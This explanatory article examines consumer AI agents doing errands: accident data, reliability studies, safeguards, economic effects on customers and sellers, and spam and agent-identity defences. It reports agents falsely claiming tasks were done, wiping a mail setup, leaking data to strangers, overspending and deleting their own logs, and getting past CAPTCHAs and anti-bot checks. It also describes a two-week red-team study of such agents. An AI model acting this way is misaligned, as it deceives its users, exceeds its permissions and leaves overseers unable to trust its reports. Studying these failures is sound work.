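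Public databases come closest to a systematic count, but they can't supply the missing rate because they collect stories that reached the press, and nobody records how many errands went well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. It has entries for the pilates class (*Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*) and the deleted inbox (*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*). The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the inbox case as number 1542 and says, more cautiously, that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. Even if every numbered case in that database had involved a personal agent, the total would equal less than two hours of accidents at the assumed rate.

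### Six agents, twenty researchers and two weeks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six OpenClaw agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and unrestricted access to email, the chat service Discord and a command line. For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users would and sometimes to try to break them. The paper describes eleven cases of failure and several unsuccessful attempts to break the agents.

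A researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an AI agent that belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting the whole mail account. After she approved this twice, Ash wiped the email setup on its machine, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

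Agents also carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then disclosed the full email that contained it. In several cases, agents reported that a task was finished when it wasn't. Such false reports make accident statistics less reliable, because users don't look for mistakes when they've been told that all went well.

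Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates. People trying to break software find more faults than people using it for everyday tasks, such as booking a dentist appointment. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and setting up email took a lot of human help.

The agents also showed little initiative. Even when their owners told them to act independently, they usually came back for detailed instructions. This kept people involved in most of what happened, and the Dot's 300 emails suggest what can happen when a user declines to stay involved. The study shows that ordinary conversation can lead agents with real tools to make destructive mistakes, but it offers little evidence of how often Muse or Dots do this in December, with newer models and more built-in checks.

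### Right once and right every time

People usually judge an agent by trying it a few times, which may tell them little about how it will perform the hundredth time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers, all at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

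The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, though about four points of that shortfall came from refusals to answer. Models with nearly equal single-try scores can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because it tends to fail the same few questions on every try. Predictable failures are easier to work around because a user can learn what not to delegate. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. A user who tests an agent twice could easily miss these intermittent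 failures.

The amount of computing an agent uses also affects its results. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 74.3% on the strict measure. A company that offers free agents to millions of people has a reason to limit computing, so a model's best published score may not reflect what users get.

These percentages don't measure how often agents fail at errands, because the models answered standalone questions without tools, and the researchers had chosen questions that some model had already failed. A real errand has more steps where an agent can make a mistake, but also more chances to notice and correct one. Kelly and colleagues cite work on agent tests in which consistency has improved more slowly than average accuracy. If that also holds for consumer products, headlines about accuracy overstate how much more dependable agents are becoming.

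### Compared with people

The same study offers one of the few direct comparisons with human error. Four people answered the original question in each group, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and were right 90.8% of the time. The best models did better on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. The researchers picked questions that models had got wrong, then kept only those that at least three of the four people had solved. On basic questions like these, the best models probably make fewer mistakes than an unaided person does at the first attempt, but nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

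This doesn't settle whether an agent runs errands more safely than its user. A fair comparison would need both to do the same errands in the same accounts. People also book the wrong date and delete the wrong file, but there is no good public record of how often.

People and the models also made different kinds of errors in the study. People did worst on arithmetic, rule-following and logic, and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. In 73% of their wrong answers, the models misread what they saw, most often positions and directions or the number of objects. That could matter for an agent that uses websites by looking at screenshots. About 40% of the failures were near misses, off by one or wrong in a single detail. A user could easily approve a booking for the 13th instead of the 14th by mistake.

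Agents also make mistakes faster than people do. Someone deleting emails by hand will probably notice a problem long before the two-hundredth email. And when one model works in millions of accounts, its mistakes can coincide. In one group of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of four variants but made few errors on the other three. If a popular airline redesigned its booking page in a confusing way, thousands of agents could choose the wrong fare on the same morning, whereas their owners would have made different mistakes. However, a company can correct an agent's fault for everybody at once, while nobody can correct the mistakes of ten million people that way.

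### Better models and more trust

Pessimists infer from all this that mass use must bring more disorder, while optimists answer that the models keep improving, and they are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the first Dots, fell 16.6 percentage points short of perfect consistency in the Google test, while GPT-6.2 Astra fell 7.6 points short. If the error rate on errands fell by the same proportion, people would have to delegate more than twice as many errands before total errors rose.

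Accidents may well increase even if agents become more accurate, because use is growing from zero. Muse went from no users to millions in six weeks. Success also leads people to delegate riskier tasks. Yue connected her main inbox after weeks of good results with a test inbox. Bird's agent had handled his calendar and restaurant bookings before he asked it to get him into a pilates class. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but it is familiar for people to hold back things like bank cards at first.

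Greater ability can make an agent's worst accidents worse. A less capable agent would have told Bird that the class was full. His found a way to move him up the list that he hadn't thought of and didn't want. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* argues more generally that smarter agents could make much worse mistakes. Greater accuracy makes errors less frequent, but a single error can do more harm when the agent is more capable and has wider access.

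The total number of accidents has therefore almost certainly risen in 2026, and will probably keep rising while millions of people take up agents. Pessimists are right to forecast more mistakes, but it doesn't follow that life gets more chaotic overall. If each errand becomes safer and people run more of them because they are useful, total harm and total benefit can both grow. Whether the harm grows faster depends heavily on what can stop an agent's error before it takes effect.

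### Confirmation, undo and spending limits

A confirmation step gives a person a chance to catch an error before the agent acts, if it asks the right person. Ash asked for confirmation twice before wiping its mail setup, but it asked the researcher who wanted the message deleted and never asked the owner, whose email it was about to destroy.

The approval step is also safer in separate software than in the model's instructions. Yue's agent lost the sentence telling it to wait. A separate program that blocked any deletion she hadn't approved would have protected the emails no matter what the model had lost. Meta's Sentinel, which must approve what Muse sends to the internet, is at least separate in this way.

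Confirming an agent's actions takes attention. If a user takes ten seconds to approve each of 20 actions a day, that adds up to more than three minutes, a third of the ten minutes the agent was supposed to save. If the agent asks only before the two actions that send something or spend money, approval takes 20 seconds. People are also more likely to read the questions when there are fewer of them. The co-founder who told his Dot to manage by itself in effect switched confirmation off because it had become a nuisance.

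Before a Dot sends an email, OpenAI's Auto-review compares the recipient and content with the user's instructions and with safety rules, according to documentation described by InternetUA. Most of the 300 emails about the office move may have been acceptable individually, and checking messages one at a time will not detect that there are too many. A rule that the Dot must ask the user before emailing the same mover a fourth time in a day would have caught the problem early.

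Undo functions help when earlier checks miss an error. An agent can move mail to a bin instead of erasing it, hold a message for a few minutes before sending it, or prefer a hotel that allows free cancellation. These measures work only if somebody notices the error in time, which is less likely when the agent falsely reports success. A good undo function therefore also includes a log that the agent cannot edit.

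Being able to undo an agent's actions protects the user more than it protects other people. A user can restore a deleted message, but nobody can make a sponsor unread a false claim, and Bird's agent could not give the stranger's place back. When an action affects other people, it is better for the agent to ask the user first. ASD recommends that a person review what agents do, particularly where other companies' services or other users may be involved.

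A spending limit is cruder but more dependable, because it works even if nobody is watching. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports for a little-known AI news site that in July a coding agent with no spending cap turned one request into 826 separate tasks and deleted most of its own logs. If the $78,000 estimate is right, the tasks cost about $94 each on average, so a limit of $100 per task could have let the whole sum through. The limit therefore has to cover the total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued in the title of an October post that nearly everything will need "default hard budget caps". The default matters because people who have never had a runaway bill are unlikely to set a cap themselves.

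A household limit of $50 a week would still have allowed the $31 eggs. Spending limits make accidents less severe but no less frequent, and they don't help with mistakes involving a deleted inbox or a waiting list. Narrower permissions help in those cases. For example, an agent that can archive mail but not delete it cannot lose an emailed lease, even if it misunderstands the request.

ASD goes further and advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and not to give them broad access. Following this advice would have prevented most of the accidents described here, but it would also rule out much of what people want agents for, since disputing a bill or arranging a move requires access to email and often to money.

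## Errands, paperwork and prices: what agents take off people's hands

Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco with 11-year-old twins, used to skip returning online purchases because it was too annoying. Now an agent called Fo handles the returns and has got her $250 back, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*. She probably wouldn't have recovered that money otherwise. Fo also booked an appointment she needed with her electric company, which Roszak said saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

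Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox to clear out old email. Muse found that a shop had cut the price of some shirts he had just bought for about $70, and suggested asking for the difference. The shop refused. Muse then drafted a request for a one-time courtesy exception, Lindsey sent it, and the shop refunded $54.11. He also had Muse phone companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saves him about $500 a year, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026).

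In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, the journalist Jeremy Caplan (2026), who is testing a dozen agents, lists a week's results, including a train booking, briefings on overnight email and an important contract he had overlooked. The briefings and the contract are the easiest part of the optimists' case to accept, because an agent that sorts mail, watches deadlines or compares published prices doesn't take up anyone else's time.

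### What researchers have measured

The evidence on whether agents save people time is almost entirely anecdotes like these, and people whose agents achieve nothing seldom make the news. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) concluded in August that most research still concerned chatbots and tools that answer questions, because software that carries out tasks was too new. Some figures exist on use, but they don't show whether anybody saved time. NPR reports that DataDome, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, found that agents' visits to retailers grew 47% on Black Friday, against 28% for human shoppers.

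The most relevant large study, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), is about ChatGPT. Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang tracked the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They estimate that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at online chores such as job hunting and planning travel, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. At those rates, an hour's work takes 22 to 34 minutes.

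The researchers inferred the gain from changes in browsing, without timing any chores, and assumed that people weren't using ChatGPT mainly for entertainment. UCLA Anderson Review reports that households that adopted it spent about as long on chores as before but more time on games, social media and streaming. If each chore takes less time and the total stays the same, people are presumably doing more chores, some of which create work for others. Agents could save more time than chatbots because they also do the clicking and phoning, but their users have more to supervise.

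### How companies profit from hassle

Some everyday nuisances come from old software and outdated rules, while others make money for companies. *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, puts the cost to American families at $165 billion a year or more in lost time and money. The report's examples are more useful than this total, which covers surcharges and spam calls as well as errands. A judge found that the radio company SiriusXM made customers talk to an employee and sit through as many as five offers before they could cancel. The US consumer finance regulator alleged that Comerica Bank deliberately dropped calls before customers reached anyone.

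Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment card records to measure how much ten large American subscription services gain from customers' inertia. When a card expires or gets lost, the customer usually has to give the service new card details, and so must decide whether to keep subscribing. Cancellations jumped at all ten services when cards were replaced, which suggests that many customers hadn't been paying attention, since a new card would make little difference to those who had. From the size of the jumps, the economists estimate that the average subscriber had only an 18% chance of actively deciding whether to continue in an ordinary month. Inertia raised the services' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200%.

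A service with the average increase would therefore lose nearly half its revenue if every subscriber reconsidered every month. An agent that checks each month whether its owner still uses a service could have much the same effect. But the estimate leaves out any change in how many people sign up. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment in which fewer people signed up for a newspaper when the subscription renewed automatically, so a company might win back some revenue from people who sign up because they trust an agent to cancel for them.

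Refunds work on the same principle, except that the company relies on people getting tired. Say an airline owes 100 passengers $200 each, and each claim takes an employee ten minutes, or $5 at $30 an hour. Paying everyone automatically would cost $20,000. If the airline makes passengers ask and only 40 persist, it spends $8,200, so the hassle saves it $11,800. If agents wait on hold and keep writing until 95 passengers have claimed, the hassle saves it only $525, and once 98 claim, paying automatically is cheaper.

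The optimistic case is strongest when airlines pay passengers automatically, because that removes the claim, the queue and the need for an agent.

### One refund claim, three kinds of customer

Until companies change, the net burden of an errand is

net burden = recipients' time + supervising time + cost of mistakes − time and money saved

One of the Groundwork report's writers spent an hour getting a refund for a cancelled flight. The estimated phone wait was more than two hours, so the writer gave up for the night. The next day an AI phone agent hung up, and the writer needed two online chat sessions to get the money.

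Assume the refund was $200 and everyone's time is worth $30 an hour. With an agent, the customer spends five minutes giving instructions and checking the result, worth $2.50. An airline employee spends ten minutes on any completed claim, worth $5. One claim in 50 goes wrong and costs the customer an hour, which averages 60 cents. The result depends on what the customer would have done without the agent:

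| Without the agent, the customer would have | Customer's gain | Airline's gain | Net burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent an hour and got the refund | $26.90 | $0 | −$26.90 |
| Given up after half an hour | $211.90 | −$205.00 | −$6.90 |
| Never tried | $196.90 | −$205.00 | +$8.10 |

The $200 drops out of the total, as the lower internet bill did. "Money saved" in the formula therefore means only money that nobody else loses, such as the price of food that would have gone to waste. The people in the middle row, who try and give up, have already spent the time, so an agent can help them and still reduce the total burden.

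In the last row, moving $200 from the airline to the person it owed takes $8.10 worth of people's time. Many people would call that cheap, and they might say the same of the benefit claims that reach German social courts. But a claim for money the airline doesn't owe takes just as much time. Lindsey's refund falls in between, since it was a courtesy the shop had no obligation to grant. Shops can afford such exceptions partly because few customers ask for them. If millions of agents ask on the same day, shops will probably stop granting them.

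### The cost of supervision

In the first row of the table, the customer would have to spend almost an hour checking the agent's work to cancel out the saving. Small interruptions are a bigger threat to savings. Six alerts a day at 20 seconds each take about 12 hours a year, worth $365, which would use up most of the $500 that Lindsey saves on subscriptions. Some alerts replace checking that people used to do themselves, so only the additional interruptions should count.

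Setting up an agent can also take time. Bill Cutrer, who runs a marketing company in Maine, said after weeks of working with OpenClaw that agents were "just really hard" to set up and work with (The Star, 2026). Muse's users skip most of that work, but they may still want to monitor spending, because surveys cited by NPR find that shoppers' trust in agents drops sharply at checkout.

They have reason to be careful. Wells Fargo now tells customers who give an agent their login details that they alone are responsible for whatever it does. Some drawbacks, such as lost privacy, don't fit into the formula. Muse could find the cheaper shirts only because it could read Lindsey's email, and another user told NPR that his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

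### When sellers change their prices

If agents help customers avoid one charge, sellers can raise another. A car rental firm might earn $10 from every customer through an add-on they forget to cancel. If assistants cancel it for half the customers, the firm loses an average of $5 per customer and has to raise its daily rate by $5 to break even. Customers with an assistant then save $5, while those without one pay $5 more than before because they still pay for the add-on on top of the higher rate.

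Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this idea in a simulated car-rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental firms. Each renter needed a car for a day of errands and would have to spend $120 on taxis without one. The firms charged about $70 a day plus two possible fees. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was an add-on of up to $12, billed automatically unless the renter or an assistant cancelled it online. Firms could change their prices, hide the fees in small print or make cancellation difficult.

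After eight rounds without assistants, Huang and Xiao gave half the renters an assistant that could cancel the add-on. They also ran copies of each market, some in which nobody got an assistant and others in which the firms couldn't change anything. Comparing the copies separates the effect of the assistants from that of the firms' response.

Across 30 such markets, renters with assistants were better off by $13.70 a day when the firms did not respond and by $8.70 when the firms could. The firms cut their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered roughly half of the lost fee income. Of the $8.70, $5 came from lower bills and $3.70 came from getting a car more often, because without assistants the same renters ended about 15% of their days without one.

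The renters who never had an assistant paid only 38 cents a day more, though the margin of error runs from about 60 cents less to $1.30 more. Huang and Xiao had used a simpler model to forecast an increase of $3.60. They attribute the smaller increase to some firms dropping fees altogether, which helped everyone. But the result depended heavily on who played the firms. In one variant, where firms kept charging high fees to renters who didn't read contracts, people without assistants paid $5.60 a day more. In another, they paid $4.70 a day less.

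The simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas perhaps one in a hundred real online shoppers, at most, opens a licence agreement. Yet they cancelled the add-on in time for only 36% of rentals without help, compared with 97% with an assistant. The $3.70 depends on a language model's tendency to put off booking a car indefinitely, which Huang and Xiao warn may not carry over to people. Prices were also still changing when the simulation ended. The result shows that sellers can take back part of the gain without harming other customers, but not how often real sellers would do so.

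The evidence that individual shoppers can save money is firmer. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment on a real marketplace, in which a tool that showed people the full price eliminated most of what hidden fees had been costing them. The experiment didn't test how sellers would respond if everybody had the tool.

### More offers, and how agents choose among them

Agents also make it cheaper to find out whether a seller is suitable. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, describe customers who check sellers one at a time and learn from what happened to earlier customers. In a simple version of the model, someone planning a party should bother to check a caterer only if

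V × Q − P − c/f > 0

Suppose a successful party is worth $1,000 to a customer (V) and a caterer charges $800 (P). Each caterer has a 10% chance of passing the customer's check (f), for example by being free that day and able to cater for an allergy, and one who passes has a 90% chance of doing a good job (Q). If each check takes half an hour on the phone, valued at $15 (c), finding a caterer who passes costs $150 on average (c/f), because it takes an average of ten checks. The customer's expected gain, QV − P − c/f, is then minus $50, so the customer doesn't look. If an agent can check for $1, the search costs $10 on average and the expected gain is $90.

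Other customers benefit too. A good caterer may fail the first few checks by bad luck, after which nobody tries it again or learns that it is good. People have more reason to keep trying when checks are easy. Lucier and colleagues prove that easier search leaves consumers better off in the long run if prices stay fixed. If sellers set their own prices, the proof covers only a special case in which all the sellers still in the running are alike.

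More thorough checks can raise prices, because if agents rule out most caterers before anyone makes a booking, each caterer who still fits has fewer rivals. The model leaves out the time caterers spend answering questions, which is where the congestion seen in the job market could reappear. It also assumes that everyone has the same search costs, so it can't be used to predict what happens when only some customers have agents.

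After finding several sellers, an agent still has to choose well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. Customers wanted certain dishes and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. Their agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. A purchase that missed any requirement was worthless to the customer.

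When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the leading models still did better than someone who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without asking about anything else. So agents can help customers by asking questions for them.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on a longer list. Agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower rivals, the strongest effect they measured. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from using faster software than from improving its food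 or lowering its prices.

These were 2025 models buying from invented businesses, and neither side learned from one purchase to the next. Newer research suggests that order still matters, though perhaps less. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit that included several older models, found that AI shoppers chose the first of two products shown to them in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The audit tested the order of a list, which hardly affected the leading models in the Microsoft study. It did not test a race to reply, which a marketplace could end by holding offers and delivering them all together.

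An agent may also steer its user towards sellers who pay the company behind it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Many more people chose sponsored e-books when an AI actively recommended them in conversation than when the books appeared in search results. The researchers also tested whether people would rather keep their book or take a dollar, and found no significant evidence that those the AI had persuaded valued their books less. Meta has a similar interest in what people buy because it takes a fee on the sales that Muse brings in.

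### Companies' own agents and people who have none

Companies can automate their side of a dispute too. If an airline wants to settle, its agent and the customer's could agree on a refund in seconds, without the ten minutes of employee time listed in the table above. But an airline that doesn't want to settle can have its agent argue for as long as the customer's does. Even crude software can save a company money, as shown by the AI phone agent that hung up on Groundwork's writer.

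A company can also require a step that agents cannot do. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, firms that accepted cancellations only by phone cut the assistants' success rate from 97% to 13%. That obstacle may not last, because Muse can make phone calls, as Lindsey found. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to block AI tools altogether.

Agents that wait on hold could lengthen phone queues for people who call for themselves, because every caller who hangs up shortens the queue for the others. For example, a company might be able to answer 60 calls an hour but get 80, with 20 callers giving up. If those 20 people had agents that stayed on hold, the queue would grow by 20 calls an hour. After three hours, a new caller without an agent would have to sit through an extra hour on hold. This is a prediction, and the company could avoid the delay by answering more calls or by fixing whatever people are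 calling about.

The people left waiting would probably be older and poorer than average. By late 2024, 24% of American households headed by someone aged 34 or younger had used ChatGPT, compared with 11% of older households, according to Stanford (2026). Wealthier households also started sooner and were more likely to keep using it. Muse is free, which removes one barrier, but someone who doesn't trust Meta with their email still has to make the phone call. That person also gains if agents force a company to let everyone cancel online, but waits longer and pays more if the company keeps its phone line and raises its price to make up for lost income.

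## Filters, fees, identity checks and limits

Companies that accept cancellations only by phone put up a barrier to keep customers' money. A professor who gets forty pitches from strangers' agents has a better reason to put up a barrier. Such barriers seem to work for email, since most people can still use their inboxes after decades of spam.

### How email survived spam

According to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, the average user without a filter would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008, or 123 a day. Silicon UK reported that, by the security company Symantec's count, spam peaked at 92.2% of all email in August 2010, or nearly 12 spam messages for every non-spam message. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts the share at 44.99%, or less than one for every non-spam message. The two companies measure different samples of email, so the size of the fall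 is approximate.

Some of the decline came from action against senders. According to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*, networks of hijacked computers sent most spam in 2010, and the FBI disabled two of them in 2011, which may explain why spam's share dropped to 70.5% that year. Such gains can be brief. Spam also plunged in November 2008, when internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company many spammers used, but it was growing again within months.

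Filters mattered more to users because they hid most of the spam that still arrived. Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops over 99.9% of spam, scams and malicious software. At 99.9%, the user who would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008 would see 45. The percentage is Google's own figure and doesn't measure how many wanted emails the filter hides.

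A filter can do this without understanding what an email is about. In a post quoted by CircleID (2019), a Google manager explained that every message has thousands of features that may help to identify spam, and machine learning finds patterns among them that people writing rules would miss. The provider's size is a great advantage, because if a spammer sends a million copies of an advert, complaints about the first few thousand can protect everyone else.

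Since 2024, Gmail has also required anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to prove that the mail comes from the domain it names, so a sender with a bad record can no longer easily pose as a bank. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reported that Google began by temporarily rejecting some of the mail that didn't comply.

These filters are unlikely to catch an agent that writes five different emails a day, because it sends no identical copies, stays far below the 5,000 threshold and uses its real address. If a platform's agents all write from one domain, a provider can still judge the domain as a whole. But a personal agent that writes from its user's own account benefits from that person's years of normal correspondence. Filters may be more likely to send a village choir's concert invitation to spam if the choir has just set up its own mail server and writes to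 300 people, and neither the choir nor its audience may ever find out.

### Postage paid in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) made an early proposal to have the sender's computer solve a puzzle instead, one that takes, say, ten seconds. Dwork and Naor wrote it after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want to charge money because they thought a note to a friend should not cost as much as a stamp.

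The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. In the simplest version, the sender's computer has to find a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a huge prime. Finding the number takes about a thousand multiplications, but checking it takes only one. The recipient's computer discards any message without a correct answer. People could exempt friends and mailing lists they had joined. Legitimate bulk senders could pay a fee for a shortcut, and the fee could go to the recipients.

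If each message took ten seconds of computing time, one computer could send at most 8,640 a day. People writing personal messages would not notice the limit, but a spammer would need far more computers.

Spammers were already using other people's computers, so they could use those machines to solve proof-of-work puzzles too. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how difficult the puzzle for each email would have to be if spammers controlled a million hijacked machines. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

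An average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, but people send email in bursts. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that a limit this strict would have delayed mail from 13% of users in their busier hours. A puzzle that took a fast computer ten seconds could also take a handheld one over an hour. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor tried to narrow this gap with puzzles that depend on the speed of a computer's memory, which varies less. That made the puzzles fairer but did nothing about stolen computers. The email expert John Levine recalled on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers that Microsoft tried a version in its own mail systems, but that all such schemes failed.

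Computing postage would be even less useful against AI agents. Laurie and Clayton estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, so ten seconds of computing cost roughly a hundredth of a cent. An iLands agent sends five emails a day even though it spends nearly 5 cents of computing on each, about 400 times as much.

### What a ten-cent deposit would do

Charging everyone real money would be expensive. In the slides for their talk, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year, and that covered only legitimate mail. A refundable deposit would mostly cost unwelcome senders. The sender puts up an amount d, and the recipient can keep it if the message was a nuisance. If the chance of that is q, writing to strangers pays only when

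p × v > c + q × d

where p is still the chance of a paying reply, v its value and c the cost of sending. The table shows how many messages each sender can send per sale and still break even, if the deposit is 10 cents and recipients keep nine out of ten.

| Sender | Cost per message | Value of a sale | Break-even without deposit | Break-even with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk software | $0.002 | $20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 217 |
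| Agent with an iLands-sized budget | $0.046 | $25 | 1 in 543 | 1 in 184 |
| Person spending a minute on each | $0.50 | $20 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 34 |

The deposit would make bulk software about as selective as if it had to pay for recipients' time. It would also help with agents whose owners don't care about sales. Sending five emails a day would add 45 cents to such an agent's usual daily cost of 23 cents, so its starting balance would last between four days and two weeks instead of two to six weeks. Someone who sends one stranger a sincere question would risk 10 cents, and would lose half a cent on average if one recipient in twenty kept the money.

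Deposits are less effective against anyone selling something valuable. Laurie and Clayton mention that a mortgage lead was worth $50, which would let bulk software break even at one sale in 543. Recipients could also create attractive addresses and keep the deposits of every agent that wrote to them, though giving the money to charity would remove the temptation. Criminals could send mail from hijacked accounts, and the owners would lose the deposits.

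The most serious objection is that a sum that is trivial for one person can be a barrier for another. Suppose employers asked for a refundable $1 deposit per application, roughly the value of the two minutes it takes to read one. A job seeker who sends 50 applications would have $50 tied up until the employers replied, which can take two months. Someone with savings would hardly notice, but someone with $80 to last until Friday could not afford to apply, even knowing the money would come back later. People without a bank card could not take part, while a rich company could buy as much of other people's attention as it liked. Fees for court filings and public records raise the same problem, with more at stake.

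A free allowance would avoid much of this harm. If the first ten applications each month cost nothing, few poor applicants would need to pay. But people would then have a reason to open several accounts, so the allowance works only if somebody checks who they are.

### Limits on how often

A rate limit, which refuses requests from an account or internet address beyond a set number, has the same weakness. It is an easy way to stop a single runaway agent, such as the Dot that sent 300 emails about an office move, but it does little when the activity comes from many senders, as with arXiv's co-authors, who can take turns submitting, or the forty iLands emails to Jeff Sebo.

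Limits also catch legitimate users at busy times, as the British email records show. A website that counts visits by internet address may treat everyone on a public library's network as one suspiciously active visitor.

Sebo could instead limit how many messages he accepts from strangers, say to ten a day. The limit would hold however many agents wrote to him. But if he accepted the first ten, agents writing at midnight would take every place before a student woke up. Choosing ten at random would be fairer, though the student would still be competing with all the agents.

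### Signed phone calls and signed agents

The phone system tried to deal with nuisance calls by checking callers' identities. Since June 2021, large American phone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls. The company where a call begins states how sure it is that the caller may use the number on display, and the company at the other end checks the signature. This makes it harder to fake a number. But YouMail, a company that blocks nuisance calls, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion automated calls in 2019 and still received about 53 billion in 2024. (Both figures include welcome calls, such as appointment reminders.)

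A nuisance caller can rent a number and get a valid signature for it. Older equipment along the route can also remove the signature. An email filter can read a whole message before anyone sees it, but a phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before anybody has spoken. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer calls from unknown numbers, which means they can also miss a call from a hospital using a new number.

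Web Bot Auth, the best-developed proposal for identifying agents, works more like signed phone calls than spam filters. At present, any program can claim to be ChatGPT by changing a line of text in its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes how websites can verify such claims. The company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. Its agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. A website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognise the agent whenever it returns. The website can let in one company's agent, slow down another's and block a third's.

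Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is harmless, who operates it, or whether a user authorised the request. They also say that an operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. They designed the scheme for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

Few companies have taken part so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six agents presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. One, BrowserUse, advertised its ability to get past anti-bot systems. Adoption may have grown since. A developer's guide, *web-bot-auth*, says that Google is experimenting with signing and that Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel already check signatures.

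Websites could encourage agents to sign their requests by giving those that do faster service. But people using an ordinary browser don't sign their requests, so a site that distrusts all unsigned visitors will end up making its human customers prove they are human. Signing helps a site admit the agents it wants, but the site still has to distinguish unsigned agents from people.

Knowing whom an agent represents would also be useful. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send a token linking them to a user's existing account without revealing the user's name. A restaurant could then limit each person to one table, however many agents they had. But if an agent booked tables at three restaurants for the same evening, the restaurants wouldn't notice unless they compared tokens. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) adds that permission to act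 should be revocable when an agent's behaviour changes.

### Checking for a person

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a correct password doesn't show that a human is logging in. Muse's users, for example, store their passwords with it so that it can log in for them. Many websites therefore use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out the squares that contain a bicycle. But agents can solve these with their language models, according to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents from the traces their browsers leave.

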